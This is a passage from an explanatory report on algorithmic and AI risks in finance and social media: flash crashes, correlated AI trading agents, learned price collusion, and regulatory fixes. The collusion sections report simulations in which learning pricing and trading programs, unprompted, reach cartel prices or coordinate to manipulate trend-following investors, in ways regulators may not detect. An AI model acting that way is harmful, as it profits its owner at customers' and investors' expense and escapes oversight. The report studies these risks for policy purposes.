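The practice may also weaken the market before a crash. Market makers are firms that earn money by standing ready to buy and sell, and the slower ones lose a little each time a fast trader gets ahead of them. They therefore have reason to take smaller positions, which would leave the market less able to absorb a large sale. Kirilenko and colleagues could not estimate this effect directly, because the CFTC cut off academic access to the data after their first results appeared.

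In 2015, US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in west London, with "spoofing", which means placing large orders and cancelling them before anyone could trade with them. He did this to mislead other traders about how many people wanted to sell, and he pleaded guilty the following year. Chiodo and Müller (2025), in *The Problem of Algorithmic Collisions*, describe his orders as part of the trigger for the crash. Spoofing can be at most part of the explanation, because orders that never trade can move a price only if others react to them, and Sarao used similar methods on many days without a crash.

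Menkveld and Yueshen (2019), in another paper called *The Flash Crash*, looked instead at trading between markets. Normally, if someone sells a lot of E-minis, traders who buy them and sell equivalent shares elsewhere spread the sale over many markets. Menkveld and Yueshen found what they call suggestive evidence that this trading broke down. The fund company then had only the buyers in the futures market to sell to, and it paid heavily for that. In INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash*, they recommend watching this kind of trading more closely as an early warning. In the official account, the same trading spread the crash from futures to shares. Both could be right about different minutes, since this trading can spread selling from futures to shares and then break down when the futures market is most short of buyers.

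Some of these explanations concern the first shock and others the loop gain. A total fall of 5% could come from a shock of 2.5% with a gain of 0.5, or from a shock of 0.5% with a gain of 0.9. The fund company's sale and Sarao's orders added to the shock. The rush to sell to the last buyers and the break between markets raised the gain. Evidence that one of these factors mattered is therefore not evidence against the others. The gain is more useful for understanding other systems, because some shock will always come along.

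### One firm's mistake

On 1 August 2012, a technician at the American trading firm Knight Capital forgot to copy new code to one of its servers. According to Chiodo and Müller, the software then failed to record completed orders as complete, so it kept placing them again. Knight lost $460 million in 45 minutes, which wiped out three-quarters of its share value. Another company acquired it later that year.

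Chiodo and Müller class the Knight incident with the flash crash as a collision between algorithms, because several programs inside Knight were involved. But the feedback loop ran entirely within the firm, and would have run the same way whatever programs the rest of the market used. Testing Knight's own system with the old code in place could have exposed the fault, whereas testing the fund company's selling program by itself could not have reproduced the crash of 6 May, which also depended on how high-frequency traders, market makers and stop-loss orders responded. The Knight incident is good evidence that software can do a lot of damage before anyone stops it, but weak evidence for the runaway claim.

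A smaller case from 2011 fits the claim better. Two booksellers on Amazon used programs to price the same biology book, *The Making of a Fly*. One program set its price at 0.9963 times the other seller's, presumably to be slightly cheaper. The other set its price at 1.270589 times its rival's, perhaps because its owner had no copy and planned to buy one from the rival after making a sale. The programs repriced once a day, which multiplied the price by about 1.266 each time and doubled it roughly every three days. It eventually reached $23,698,655.93. Either rule would have been harmless if the other seller had kept a fixed price.

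### Forced selling

The booksellers and high-frequency traders could have acted differently, but borrowing creates a loop in which a falling price forces people to sell. If a trader puts up $10 and borrows $90 to buy $100 of bitcoin, a 10% fall would wipe out the trader's own money, so the exchange's software sells the bitcoin before the price falls that far. The sale pushes the price down further and brings the next borrower closer to a forced sale.

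This happened on a very large scale in October 2025. On 10 October, President Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff on Chinese goods, and cryptocurrency prices dropped. Within about a day, exchanges forcibly closed around $19 billion of positions built on borrowed money, according to the data firm CoinGlass. Bitcoin fell by more than 10%, and many smaller currencies fell much further.

The loop gain of forced selling is the amount that a 1% fall forces borrowers to sell, multiplied by how far each dollar of selling moves the price. In an invented example, each 1% fall forces $200 million of sales, and each $100 million of sales lowers the price by 0.3%. The gain is then 0.6, and an initial 1% fall grows to 2.5%. If some buyers withdraw, so that $100 million of sales lowers the price by 0.45%, the gain rises to 0.9 and the same initial fall grows to 10%, even though the borrowers have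 not changed. The loop stops when too few borrowers are left near the point of forced sale, or when buyers return.

We can't tell from the $19 billion total how much of the October fall the loop caused. Fear of a trade war was a reason for prices to drop even without any borrowing, and nobody can rerun the day to separate the two. But this event and the British pound's flash crash in October 2016 both make it harder to treat the 2010 crash as a quirk of how one market worked.

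### Why it matters that programs are alike

Trading programs that buy when prices fall protect the market by offsetting those that sell. If every program follows the same selling rule, the market doesn't have that protection.

Similar programs also tend to act at the same moment. Suppose ten programs will each sell once, and each sale lowers the price by 0.4%. In one market, the first program sells after the price falls 1%, the second after it falls 2%, and so on up to 10%. In another, all ten sell after the price falls 2%.

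| First shock | Final fall, different triggers | Final fall, same trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9% | 2.7% | 1.9% |
| 2.0% | 2.8% | 6.0% |

The market with identical programs is calmer until the shock reaches 2%, and then much worse.

This is not a new danger. Before the stock market crash of October 1987, investors had put $60–90 billion under a common formula for selling as prices fell. Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, mentions that episode in a study of what might happen if AI agents managed many people's savings. The study includes a formula for the loop gain:

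*g* = *απε* × *λ*/*D*

Here *α* is the share of the market that AI agents manage, *π* is the fraction of that money under an automatic selling rule, and *ε* is how much the rule sells for a given fall. The last term, *λ*/*D*, is how far a given sale moves the price, and it increases as the market's depth *D* shrinks. With invented values of 0.1 for *α*, 0.8 for *π*, 2 for *ε* and 5 for *λ*/*D*, the gain is 0.8, so a shock grows to five times its size. If half as much of the money is under the rule, the gain is 0.4 and the shock grows to about 1.7 times its size.

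Kohli then built a more realistic simulation, based on 33 years of American share prices. Its agents adjust their holdings according to an AI model's opinions, but they also follow automatic risk rules: some cut their holdings when prices become more volatile, and some sell half of them after losing 15%. In the worst 1% of five-day periods, the agents' trading pushed the market down by at least 0.62% when they managed 1% of it and by at least 2.16% when they managed 15%. Overall volatility rose only from 19.5% a year with no agents to 19.7%, so the danger would be hard to see in ordinary statistics.

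The simulation had no sharp threshold beyond which price moves became self-sustaining, because each additional sale moved the price less than the one before. Even in a version without this damping, the estimated loop gain was only 0.06. Removing the gain from Kohli's index of market fragility did not worsen its forecasts. These results suggest that the agents did damage mostly by responding to the same event at the same time, which made the first shock larger, and only slightly by responding to one another.

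Tobias Adrian, who leads the International Monetary Fund's work on overseeing the financial sector, warned of something similar in July. In *How Central Banks Can Contain Financial Stability Risks as AI Accelerates Change* (Adrian, 2026), he wrote that future flash crashes may come less from coding errors than from many AI systems "reacting in parallel to the same information". He accepts that AI normally makes trading cheaper and buyers easier to find. But some AI-based funds also change their holdings much faster than traditional ones, which amplifies swings when many models respond to similar signals. The Bank of England's deputy governor, Sarah Breeden, also warned about AI agents that all act identically (The Next Web, 2026).

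Adrian also warned regulators against steering firms towards a small set of approved AI providers. But Kohli found that spreading the agents across more providers did almost nothing to reduce market-wide selling, because the AI models' opinions mostly led the agents to move money between shares rather than out of the market. Changing the automatic rules worked much better. When the agents had varied settings, traded more gradually and faced a limit on their combined trading, the severe falls they caused shrank by 63%.

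The number of providers mattered when only one of them was affected. Feeding false bad news to a provider that served 80% of the agents pushed the market down by 1.05%, compared with 0.19% when the affected provider was one of ten equal ones. When the news reached every provider, the number of providers made little difference. Adrian's advice would therefore limit the damage from a fault at one company, but it would not stop differently built agents from selling on the same signal.

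How AI agents behave in a falling market is less certain than these models suggest. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena (2026) simulated a market with agents whose decisions they based on those of three real language models. The original simulated crash was 9.2%, about as large as the Dow Jones index's fall at its lowest point on 6 May 2010. Adding 400 agents that sold when prices fell increased it to 17.3%. If the original crash counts as the first shock, the agents' loop gain was about 0.47. Automatic halts and strict loss limits outside the language model removed the effect.

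In experiments described by the ECB, the euro area's central bank, language models playing investors were unpredictable because they could not tell what the others would do, and this lack of coordination was a source of instability. Giving each model its own imprecise information about the economy made their beliefs more alike and led them to take the same action. Similar beliefs are dangerous when they make everyone sell, but they can also help investors agree that they don't need to sell.

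### The case for a precedent

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) argues that large numbers of interacting AI agents create risks that studying one agent would not reveal. It cites the flash crash research as evidence that errors that are acceptable in isolation can compound in a network. Making each agent loyal to its own user neither removes this risk nor prevents conflict between users who want different things.

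Several features of AI agents could make such cascades more likely. Developers can easily copy a trained model, so thousands of agents may share a weakness. Developers also mostly test their systems alone, although the systems will interact with others once in use. Competition favours agents that act without waiting for human approval, because they are faster. Hammond and colleagues wrote in February 2025 that groups of advanced agents were still relatively rare. By September 2026, the brokerage Robinhood had reported more than 150,000 accounts in which AI agents trade, according to Wang and Saxena.

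Chiodo and Müller add that the people running an algorithm often don't know which others it will meet. A stock exchange at least receives every order placed on it, but most places where software interacts have no equivalent. As an example outside finance, they imagine several electricity companies that each control customers' car chargers and appliances. Each company's software finds the time of night when demand is lowest and switches everything on then. If they all choose 2 a.m., the sudden demand could destabilize the grid, even though each company was trying to spread the load. As in Kohli's simulation, the problem arises because similar programs act on the same information, even if they don't react to one another.

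The flash crash supports this argument because ordinary programs, built by competent firms and running mostly as intended, together produced an outcome that almost nobody wanted. It is much weaker evidence about how often this will happen or how bad it will be.

### How well the precedent fits

No program on 6 May had a wrong goal in the usual sense. High-frequency programs made money for their owners, and systems that stopped trading protected their owners. The crash is therefore poor evidence about machines that pursue their own goals, but better evidence for Hammond and colleagues' point that agents that serve their owners faithfully can still do harm together.

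The fund company's program is a partial exception. Its owner presumably wanted to sell without driving the price down, and the program used trading volume as a stand-in for liquidity, the readiness of other traders to buy at close to the current price. High volume is normally a good sign of liquidity, but that afternoon much of it came from fast traders passing contracts to one another, so the program sold faster as real buyers disappeared. The wrong-target claim and the runaway claim both apply here, because the poor proxy did little harm until other programs' reactions inflated trading volume.

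Stock prices were also tied to the value of real companies. A share is a claim on a company's future profits, and the prospects of large companies did not collapse between 2:40 and 2:45. People who knew this could make money by buying, and a five-second pause was enough for buyers to start returning to the E-mini. The two booksellers' programs had no such outside reference. Each set its price using only the other's, so the price grew until one of the sellers noticed.

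Whether groups of AI agents will have an anchor depends on their task. Agents that trade shares have one as long as enough traders with money can still judge what a share is worth. Brunnermeier (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, argues that AI agents could weaken even this anchor by making prices harder to read, because people may be unable to interpret how the agents make decisions. His remedies include separate markets that preserve a human fallback. Agents that summarize one another's reports might have no anchor if none of them checks the original facts.

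Finally, exchanges could undo some of the damage because they had a record of every trade and the authority to cancel it. Kirilenko and colleagues judged that such events shake confidence for a while but probably have little effect on how well markets direct money to where it is useful. But the 60% threshold meant that an investor whose stop-loss order sold at half the 2:40 price had to accept the loss. In October 2025, no authority cancelled the forced sales of cryptocurrency, so most borrowers whose positions the exchanges had closed did not get them back when prices recovered.

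## Trading and pricing algorithms that learn to collude or manipulate

The programs involved in the flash crash mostly followed rules that people had written, and almost nobody gained from the result. A program that learns from experience may instead find a strategy that nobody wrote and that makes money for its owner while harming other people. The best-studied example is algorithmic collusion, in which pricing or trading programs reach a cartel-like outcome without anyone telling them to. Simulations show in detail how this can happen. Evidence from real markets is much more limited, and it covers changes in profit margins, not what the software had learned.

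### Two sellers that learn to keep prices high

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) simulated two sellers of similar products. In each period both set a price simultaneously, and the cheaper one sells more. Each unit costs 1 to make. If each seller maximizes only its own profit in the current period, both end up charging about 1.47, the competitive price in this model. A cartel would charge about 1.92.

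Each program chose among 15 prices, from slightly below the competitive price to slightly above the cartel price. It remembered only the two prices from the previous period and started out knowing nothing about costs, customers or its rival. The programs used Q-learning, which keeps a table of estimates. Here the table had one entry for every combination of two remembered prices and one new price, or 3,375 in all. The entry *Q*(*s*, *a*) estimates the total profit, now and later, from charging price *a* after the remembered prices *s*. After each period the program updates one entry:

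*Q*(*s*, *a*) ← (1 − *α*) *Q*(*s*, *a*) + *α* [*π* + *δ* max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′)]

Here *π* is the profit just earned, *s*′ is the new pair of prices, and the last term is the highest entry available after that pair. The learning rate *α* sets how far the estimate moves. The discount factor *δ* sets how much future profit counts, as *γ* did for recommenders. Suppose *α* is 0.15, *δ* is 0.95 and the old entry is 6. If the program earns 0.35 and the best next entry is 6.2, the new entry is about 6.04.

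The program usually charges the price with the highest entry. Sometimes it picks a price at random, so it learns about prices it would otherwise ignore, and it does this less often over time.

Calvano and colleagues repeated the game 1,000 times for each combination of settings. The programs almost always settled on prices above the competitive level, though rarely as high as a cartel's. On a scale where 0% is the competitive profit and 100% is the cartel's, average profits ended between 70% and 90%. In the setting the researchers studied most closely, the figure was 85%, meaning each seller earned about 44% more profit than it would under competition.

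### Why neither seller undercuts the other

High prices alone don't prove collusion, because programs that learn badly may overcharge too. Economists call it collusion only when sellers keep prices high because rivals would later punish a seller that cut its price. In an earlier simulation by the computer scientists Waltman and Kaymak, even programs that had no memory and ignored the future charged high prices. Such programs can't punish a rival, so they had probably failed to find the best strategy.

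To test for punishment directly, Calvano and colleagues waited until the programs had settled, then forced one to cut its price for a single period before letting it return to its own strategy. If both are charging 1.78 and one cuts to 1.58, the price-cutter earns about 10% more in that period, by the model's demand formula. In the next period, its rival drops to roughly 1.54 and the price-cutter itself charges about 1.55, so each earns over a fifth less than before the cut. Prices then climb back, usually within five to seven periods. Overall, the price-cutter loses 3–4% when later profits are counted at their discounted value. More than 95% of forced cuts were unprofitable.

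The researchers also removed the conditions that collusion needs. A program with no memory can't detect that its rival has cut its price, and the threat of a price war doesn't deter a program that gives future profit little weight. Both kinds of program set almost competitive prices. With *δ* at 0.35, for instance, the profit figure fell to 16%, and the coarse list of prices could account for most of that 16%.

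Adding sellers weakened the collusion but didn't end it. The 85% figure fell to 64% with three sellers and 56% with four. A competitor that entered and left the market at random weakened it more, because it made many price cuts profitable. *Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks* (2025) reports a simulation in which Q-learning sellers could see whether demand was high or low. Sellers have the most to gain from undercutting when demand is high, because there are more sales to take, and the learned prices rose and fell over the demand cycle as the theory of collusion predicts. Programs that were just bad at learning would be unlikely to produce that pattern.

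### Whether learning could be fast enough

With settings in the middle of the range, the two programs took an average of 850,000 periods to settle. That is about 97 years if sellers change prices every hour, 19 months if they do so every minute, and 10 days if they do so every second. They took this long mainly because each program was learning about a rival that still charged random prices some of the time, so neither could settle until both had nearly stopped experimenting.

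*Artificial Collusion*, a critique of these simulations, argues that Q-learning finds collusive strategies "only on timescales irrelevant to the firm's objective". With a discount factor *δ* of 0.95, profit 100 periods ahead is worth only 0.6% as much as profit now, so a firm that discounted profit at this rate would never wait hundreds of thousands of periods for an algorithm to learn to collude. The paper also objects that the simulated competitors are committed to the same algorithm and start at the same time. A real firm can switch software at any time, and its rival may have bought a different product a year earlier.

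Slow learning may be less of a problem than it appears, because profits in the simulations began to rise long before the programs settled, and a firm could train its program on a computer in a few seconds. To test whether such training would carry over, Calvano and colleagues paired trained programs with new partners. The profit figure fell from 85% to about 20%, because each original pair had learned its own way of coordinating. It then recovered most of the loss in less than a tenth of the original learning time.

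The objection about time is strong against Q-learning in an ordinary shop, but weaker against faster methods and in financial markets. Q-learning is slow by design, correcting only one table entry per period, and financial markets can produce millions of interactions within days or even hours. The objection about identical programs is harder to answer, because Calvano and colleagues didn't test different kinds of algorithm against each other. They also left out lasting changes in one firm's costs. When such changes occur, a seller can't easily tell whether a rival cut its price to steal customers or because it found a cheaper supplier.

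### German petrol stations

Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, looked for effects of pricing software in a real market, German petrol stations, where it became widely available in 2017. They did not know which stations had bought the software or when, so they inferred adoption from structural breaks (sudden, lasting changes) in behaviour that software would be expected to alter, such as how often a station changed its price and how quickly it reacted to a nearby rival. Most of the breaks fell around the time the software became widely available, which makes the inference more credible.

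Station owners might have bought the software just as local business was picking up, in which case their margins would have risen anyway. The researchers therefore relied on adoption decisions by each brand's headquarters, which affect whether a particular station gets the software but are unlikely to have resulted from conditions at that station.

In a 2020 version of the study, Assad and her co-authors estimated that adoption raised margins by 9% at stations with local competitors and had no effect at stations without any. In markets with exactly two stations, margins did not change when only one adopted, but rose by 28% when both did. With a 28% rise, a hypothetical station earning 8 cents on a litre priced at €1.40 would earn about 10.2 cents, and drivers would pay less than 2% more, an increase that any one customer would find hard to notice.

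The pattern of the gains matters more than their size. If the software had only become better at predicting demand, it should also have helped stations without competitors and stations whose rivals had not adopted it. A gain that appears only when both rivals use software suggests that they had begun to compete less.

This does not show that the software had learned to collude. If both stations use a hand-written rule that matches any nearby price cut within minutes, neither can win customers by cutting its price, and margins can rise without any learning. Alternatively, both stations may have bought their software from the same supplier. Clark and Ershov's (2023) summary, also called *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, discusses the concern that a supplier could act as a hub for coordination or collusion among the firms that use its software. The researchers said they knew of no direct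 evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any software firm or fuel brand.

Nobody has yet shown, for the same market, both that margins rose and that a learned punishment strategy kept them up. Calvano and colleagues could inspect every entry in their programs' tables and force a price cut to see what followed, but their market was artificial. Assad and colleagues studied prices that drivers actually paid, but could not inspect the software that set them.

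### Traders that learn to hold back

Collusion is different in a financial market, where traders compete by trading on information. If several speculators learn that a share is worth more than its price, each wants to buy a lot. Their buying soon pushes the price up until no profit is left. They would earn more in total if they all bought slowly, but each could gain by buying faster than the rest.

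Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, replaced such speculators with Q-learning programs in a simulated market. The other participants included a market maker and "noise traders", whose buying and selling has nothing to do with the share's value. The programs often learned to hold back, and earned more than they would have by competing. Goldstein (2026), in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, explains that they learned this in two quite different ways, depending on the amount of noise trading.

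With little noise, the price is a good sign of what the other speculators are doing. The programs learned a price-trigger strategy, in which each traded cautiously as long as the price stayed within a range. If one traded aggressively enough to push the price out of that range, the others responded by trading aggressively too, which lowered everyone's profit. This works like the sellers' price wars, except that the traders watch the market price instead of one another's choices.

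When there is a lot of noise, the programs can't infer enough about anyone's behaviour from the price for that to work. They still traded cautiously, but because of a bias in how they learned. In an invented example that ignores later profits, aggressive trading earns 1.2 on average and cautious trading earns 1.0. If *α* is 0.3, one unlucky aggressive trade that loses 1.8 lowers the program's estimate for aggressive trading from 1.2 to 0.3. The program then prefers cautious trading, so it rarely tries the aggressive strategy again and rarely gets to correct the estimate. A lucky trade doesn't cause a similarly lasting error, because the program keeps using an overrated strategy until the results bring its estimate down.

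Goldstein calls the first route "artificial intelligence" and the second "artificial stupidity". Neither worked at intermediate levels of noise, and profits fell. The second route isn't collusion by the definition Calvano and colleagues use, because a trader could earn more by trading more boldly. Calvano and colleagues expected firms to get rid of programs that made such mistakes. But when every speculator's program makes the same mistake, the speculators all earn more than they would under competition, so they may see little reason to look for a fault.

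Other investors lose in either case. Prices reflect the speculators' information less well, and liquidity is lower.

Goldstein argues that these results are more credible than experiments on people, because a program can't distinguish a laboratory from a real market and so won't behave differently in one. This only partly resolves the usual worry about laboratory results, because real markets still differ from simulated ones, and changing only the amount of noise changed whether these programs held back and why. Goldstein also notes that no available data show which traders use which algorithms. Finance therefore has no counterpart to the petrol study, and all of this evidence comes from simulations.

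### Planning ahead to exploit trend-followers

The same three researchers then gave their speculators some ability to plan. An ordinary Q-learning program reacts to what has worked before, while a planning program also has some means of anticipating how its actions will change the market. Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (October 2026) presents the research as showing how such speculators could coordinate to manipulate positive-feedback investors, who buy because a price has risen and sell because it has fallen.

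*Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*, the underlying paper, describes a market with those investors, a few well-informed speculators, and arbitrageurs, who trade against wrong prices but have limited capital. The speculators buy aggressively at the same time to create a bubble, then coordinate their selling. They can do the reverse when a price is falling.

Suppose good news raises the value of a share from $100 to $102. Competing speculators would buy until the price reached $102, but the planning speculators keep buying until it reaches $104. Trend-followers see the rise and buy too, pushing the price to $108. If the speculators paid $102 on average and sell at an average of $106 as the price falls back, they make $4 a share. Much of that comes from trend-followers who bought near the top and now hold shares worth $102.

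Buying a share worth $102 for $103 is a mistake if a program considers only the current trade. It makes sense only if the program accounts for what trend-followers will do next. Each speculator also has an incentive to sell just before the others, which would end the bubble early. Goldstein says the scheme is held together by something similar to the price-trigger strategy but more complicated. Again, the programs did not communicate, and nobody told them to manipulate anything.

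This result bears more directly on advanced AI than the pricing studies do. The reactive and planning programs both had profit as their goal, but only the planning programs produced the bubble. Adding a capability without changing the goal led to a more harmful strategy, as Russell's argument predicts. However, the researchers put exploitable investors into the market and kept the arbitrageurs short of money. The simulation shows that planning programs can find such a scheme where one exists, but not how often one exists in real markets.

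The simulation also complicates the idea that a share's real value protects its price, as it helped to do in the flash crash. Here the best-informed traders move the price away from that value, and the others who could correct it can't afford to trade enough to do so.

### What regulators can act on

Competition law mostly targets explicit agreements between companies. Calvano and colleagues explain that authorities are fairly lenient towards tacit collusion, where sellers keep prices high without an agreement, partly because it is thought to be extremely difficult for people. According to Goldstein, financial regulators make a similar assumption and look for evidence of communication or intent. Programs that learn by trial and error leave no evidence of either. Both works conclude that the rules may have to change.

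Investigators can rerun a pricing program to see how it reacts to a price cut, which they can't do with a sales manager. Calvano and colleagues point out that authorities could demand a company's program and test it in a simulation of its industry. They could force a price cut, as the researchers did, and watch for a price war followed by a return to high prices. The test would be less informative if the program had learned to coordinate with one particular rival and the authorities had only one of the two programs.

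Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank of England committee that oversees Britain's financial stability, warned in *Monsters in the deep?* (Hall, 2024) about "deep trading agents", which are partly autonomous and which human traders may not fully understand. According to Global Trading's article of the same name, he thought these agents could collude in ways that evade detection, called for rigorous testing and said that heads of trading would be held responsible if something went wrong. In October 2025 he told members of parliament that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at that time (Les Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*).

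Hall returned to the subject on 11 November 2026 in a speech titled "Principals and Agents" at a workshop on quantitative finance. In economics, a principal delegates a task and an agent carries it out. Hall warned that autonomous trading agents could behave collusively, amplify price swings and threaten the supply of liquidity, according to Jakubowski (2026), in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*. Similar programs can amplify a fall in prices without colluding, by reacting to the same event. The warning shows that a senior official takes the simulations seriously, but it isn't further evidence that trading programs have colluded.

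### What carries over to more capable systems

The simulations show that a harmful strategy can come from very simple learning and a plain goal. Nobody gave the sellers a flawed measure of profit or told them to avoid competing. A table of 3,375 numbers and a rule for updating them were enough, as long as the program valued future profit and could respond to what its rival had done. A general agent with a long-term goal would normally meet both conditions.

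A pricing algorithm that learns to collude is aligned with the firm that owns it, because it earns the firm more profit. It conflicts with the interests of customers and society. The law forbids companies to agree on high prices, but may not forbid software from arriving at them without an agreement. A developer who checked only whether the algorithm served its owner would find nothing wrong.

We still don't know how readily this happens outside simulations. The petrol study makes it plausible that pricing software has already weakened competition in one market, but not that the software discovered how to do so. Researchers also knew what to test for in the simulations because the strategies were familiar. Economists had described punishment by price war, and regulators had worried about traders who pump up a price and sell, long before any program learned to do either.

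## How quickly these systems were corrected

According to the slow-repair claim, institutions leave a harmful system running for years after they can see the harm. Stock markets and social media have both been around long enough to test this, and the results differ sharply. American regulators approved a new safeguard five weeks after the flash crash of May 2010. Facebook's own research on Instagram and teenage girls became public in September 2021, but most US states did not secure limits on teenagers' use of the app until August 2026.

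### Brakes on the stock market

The new safeguard was a circuit breaker for individual shares. If a share in the S&P 500 moved 10% within five minutes, every US exchange had to stop trading it for five minutes. Covering every exchange mattered because, during the crash, the New York Stock Exchange had slowed trading in some shares under its own rule, but other exchanges carried on, and orders went to them even though they had few buyers.

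This circuit breaker acted only after someone had traded at a bad price, so a single mistaken trade could halt trading in a healthy share. In April 2013, exchanges began to replace it with price bands, under a plan called "limit up-limit down". Software works out a share's average price over the previous five minutes and, for most large companies, blocks any trade more than 5% above or below it. If the average is $40, nobody can sell for less than $38. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share stops for five minutes. The bands prevent trades at a penny like those the exchanges had to cancel in 2010.

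Exchanges also lowered the threshold for halting the whole market. The old rule required a 10% fall in the Dow Jones index and did not stop trading on 6 May. Under the new rule, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 from the previous day's close stops all share trading for 15 minutes. A 13% fall stops it again, and a 20% fall closes the market for the day. The S&P 500 was down about 8.6% at its lowest point on 6 May, which would have triggered the new rule.

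All these rules interrupt a feedback loop without changing how strongly it amplifies price moves. They help if people use the pause to notice that a price makes no sense and start buying, as they did after the five-second halt in the E-mini.

The price bands were severely tested on 24 August 2015, when fears about China's economy set off heavy selling. The SEC's staff counted 1,278 trading pauses in 471 securities that day. Most were in exchange-traded funds, which hold a basket of shares. A fund's price normally stays close to the value of its basket because traders buy whichever is cheaper and sell the other. That morning, many shares had not opened or were not trading, so traders couldn't tell what the funds were worth and held back. Some funds fell much further than the shares in their baskets. Each pause protected one security but removed a price that traders in other securities relied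 on. Like the programs in the flash crash, the safeguards worked individually but interacted badly. Exchanges then changed how trading restarts after a pause.

The market-wide circuit breaker tripped four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. An industry working group later concluded that it had worked as intended, but the S&P 500 still closed 12% down on 16 March. Since the pandemic was a real reason for prices to fall, those days are weak evidence of whether the breaker can stop a fall caused by trading programs reacting to each other.

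A badly designed trading halt can make a sell-off worse. In January 2016, China introduced a rule that halted share trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. Because the thresholds were so close together, investors had reason to sell as prices neared the first, before the second stopped them from trading. The market closed early on the rule's first day and within half an hour of opening on its fourth. Regulators then withdrew the rule.

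Repairs to markets took much longer when they needed new infrastructure. In July 2012 the SEC ordered the industry to build a single record of every order for US shares, which would have made the 2010 crash far easier to reconstruct. Brokers began reporting to it in 2020.

### A possible brake for AI agents

Existing circuit breakers respond to prices, regardless of who is trading. Regulators have begun to ask whether AI agents need a separate safeguard. In *Agents of change*, a speech given in Portugal on 30 June, Breeden (2026) suggested studying whether markets need an emergency brake for AI, which would restrict or halt all trading if malfunctioning models set off a crash. Seers (2026) reported this as a measure under consideration, but the speech presents it as one of several research questions, alongside whether developers could build public policy goals into trading agents. The Bank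 of England is running simulations with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements to find out which features of an agent's design cause herding.

A switch that stopped only AI agents would be harder to build than a price band. Exchanges would have to know which orders came from agents, and no available data show which traders use which algorithms. Stopping the agents could also remove buyers while prices are falling, as happened in 2010 when many firms' systems shut themselves down.

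Still, Breeden raised the question before AI agents had caused any known crash. According to the speech, trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research. The Bank had previously been more relaxed, and Seers describes years of insistence that existing rules were sufficient. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reports that in April the Bank rejected a parliamentary committee's charge that it was taking a "wait-and-see" approach. A regulator that studies a failure in advance is doing better than the slow-repair claim would lead us to expect, though such research doesn't yet restrict any trading agent.

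### From leaked research to a settlement

In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, gave many internal documents to the SEC and the *Wall Street Journal*. According to a 2019 slide, Instagram made body image issues worse for one in three teenage girls. Facebook replied that the figure covered only girls who already felt bad about their bodies. The research relied on girls' own judgements of Instagram's effect on them, so it could not establish a cause. Facebook was much better placed than anyone outside the company to run experiments that might have established one.

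The European Union adopted a general law, the Digital Services Act, in 2022, and it has applied to the largest platforms since August 2023. These platforms must assess and reduce the risks their recommenders pose to society, pay for yearly audits, offer a feed that doesn't rely on profiling the user, and give approved researchers access to data. The European Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual revenue.

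Enforcement has been slow. The Commission issued its first fine, €120 million against X, in December 2025, two years after it opened the case. One of the three violations was obstructing researchers' access to public data, and none concerned how X ranks posts. In February 2026 the Commission reached a preliminary finding that TikTok's design was addictive, citing endless scrolling, autoplay, notifications and the recommender. TikTok disputed this, and a preliminary finding doesn't oblige a company to change anything.

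In the United States, change came through the courts. A group of states sued Meta in 2023, accusing it of designing Facebook and Instagram to make children use them compulsively and of misleading the public about the risks. The trial began on 18 August 2026. Eight days later Meta settled with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, without admitting wrongdoing. The table shows the main terms, mostly from the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026). Only a parent can lift the two time restrictions. The settlement was subject to court approval.

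| Term | Basic version | If rival platforms accept similar terms |
|---|---|---|
| Daily limit for under-18s | 2 hours | 1 hour |
| Night-time block | midnight to 6 a.m. | 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. |
| Payments to the states over ten years | at least $12.1 billion | up to $17.1 billion |

Meta must also stop notifications to teenagers at night and during school hours, hide like counts from them, ban filters that imitate cosmetic surgery, and offer them a feed that isn't personalized. Most of these duties last ten years, but CyberInsider reports that the daily limit and night-time block initially last only five.

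PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* gives the payment totals and contrasts them with Meta's own figure of about $18 billion. A separate agreement with Texas appears to explain the difference, since AEI's *Meta's Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026) puts the combined value of the two agreements at about $18 billion. Meta's revenue in 2025 was $201 billion, according to AP's *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026). The guaranteed $12.1 billion therefore costs the company about 0.6% of that amount each year, or a little over two days' revenue.

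### How far the reforms depend on TikTok and YouTube

Meta must apply the basic limits whatever its rivals do, and only the stricter limits and roughly $5 billion of the settlement money depend on them. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) says that TikTok, YouTube and Snap can meet the condition by settling on similar terms, becoming subject to equivalent laws, or complying voluntarily in a way that can be verified. In its own account, Meta names only TikTok and YouTube and says they would also have to match its extra payment.

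Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) says the condition exists because teenagers restricted on one app "simply move to another". Meta benefits from this argument, but Spangler's *TikTok, YouTube, Snapchat need to sign on to teen-use deal by Meta* (2026) reports that independent researchers also think the deal will work only if TikTok, YouTube and Snapchat join.

Suppose a limit cuts a teenager's time on Instagram by 20 minutes a day, but the teenager spends 15 of those minutes on TikTok instead. Total use falls by only 5 minutes. If both apps adopt the limit and no third app benefits, each loses 20 minutes and total use falls by 40. A company that acts alone therefore loses as much use as it would under a common rule, but reduces total use by much less.

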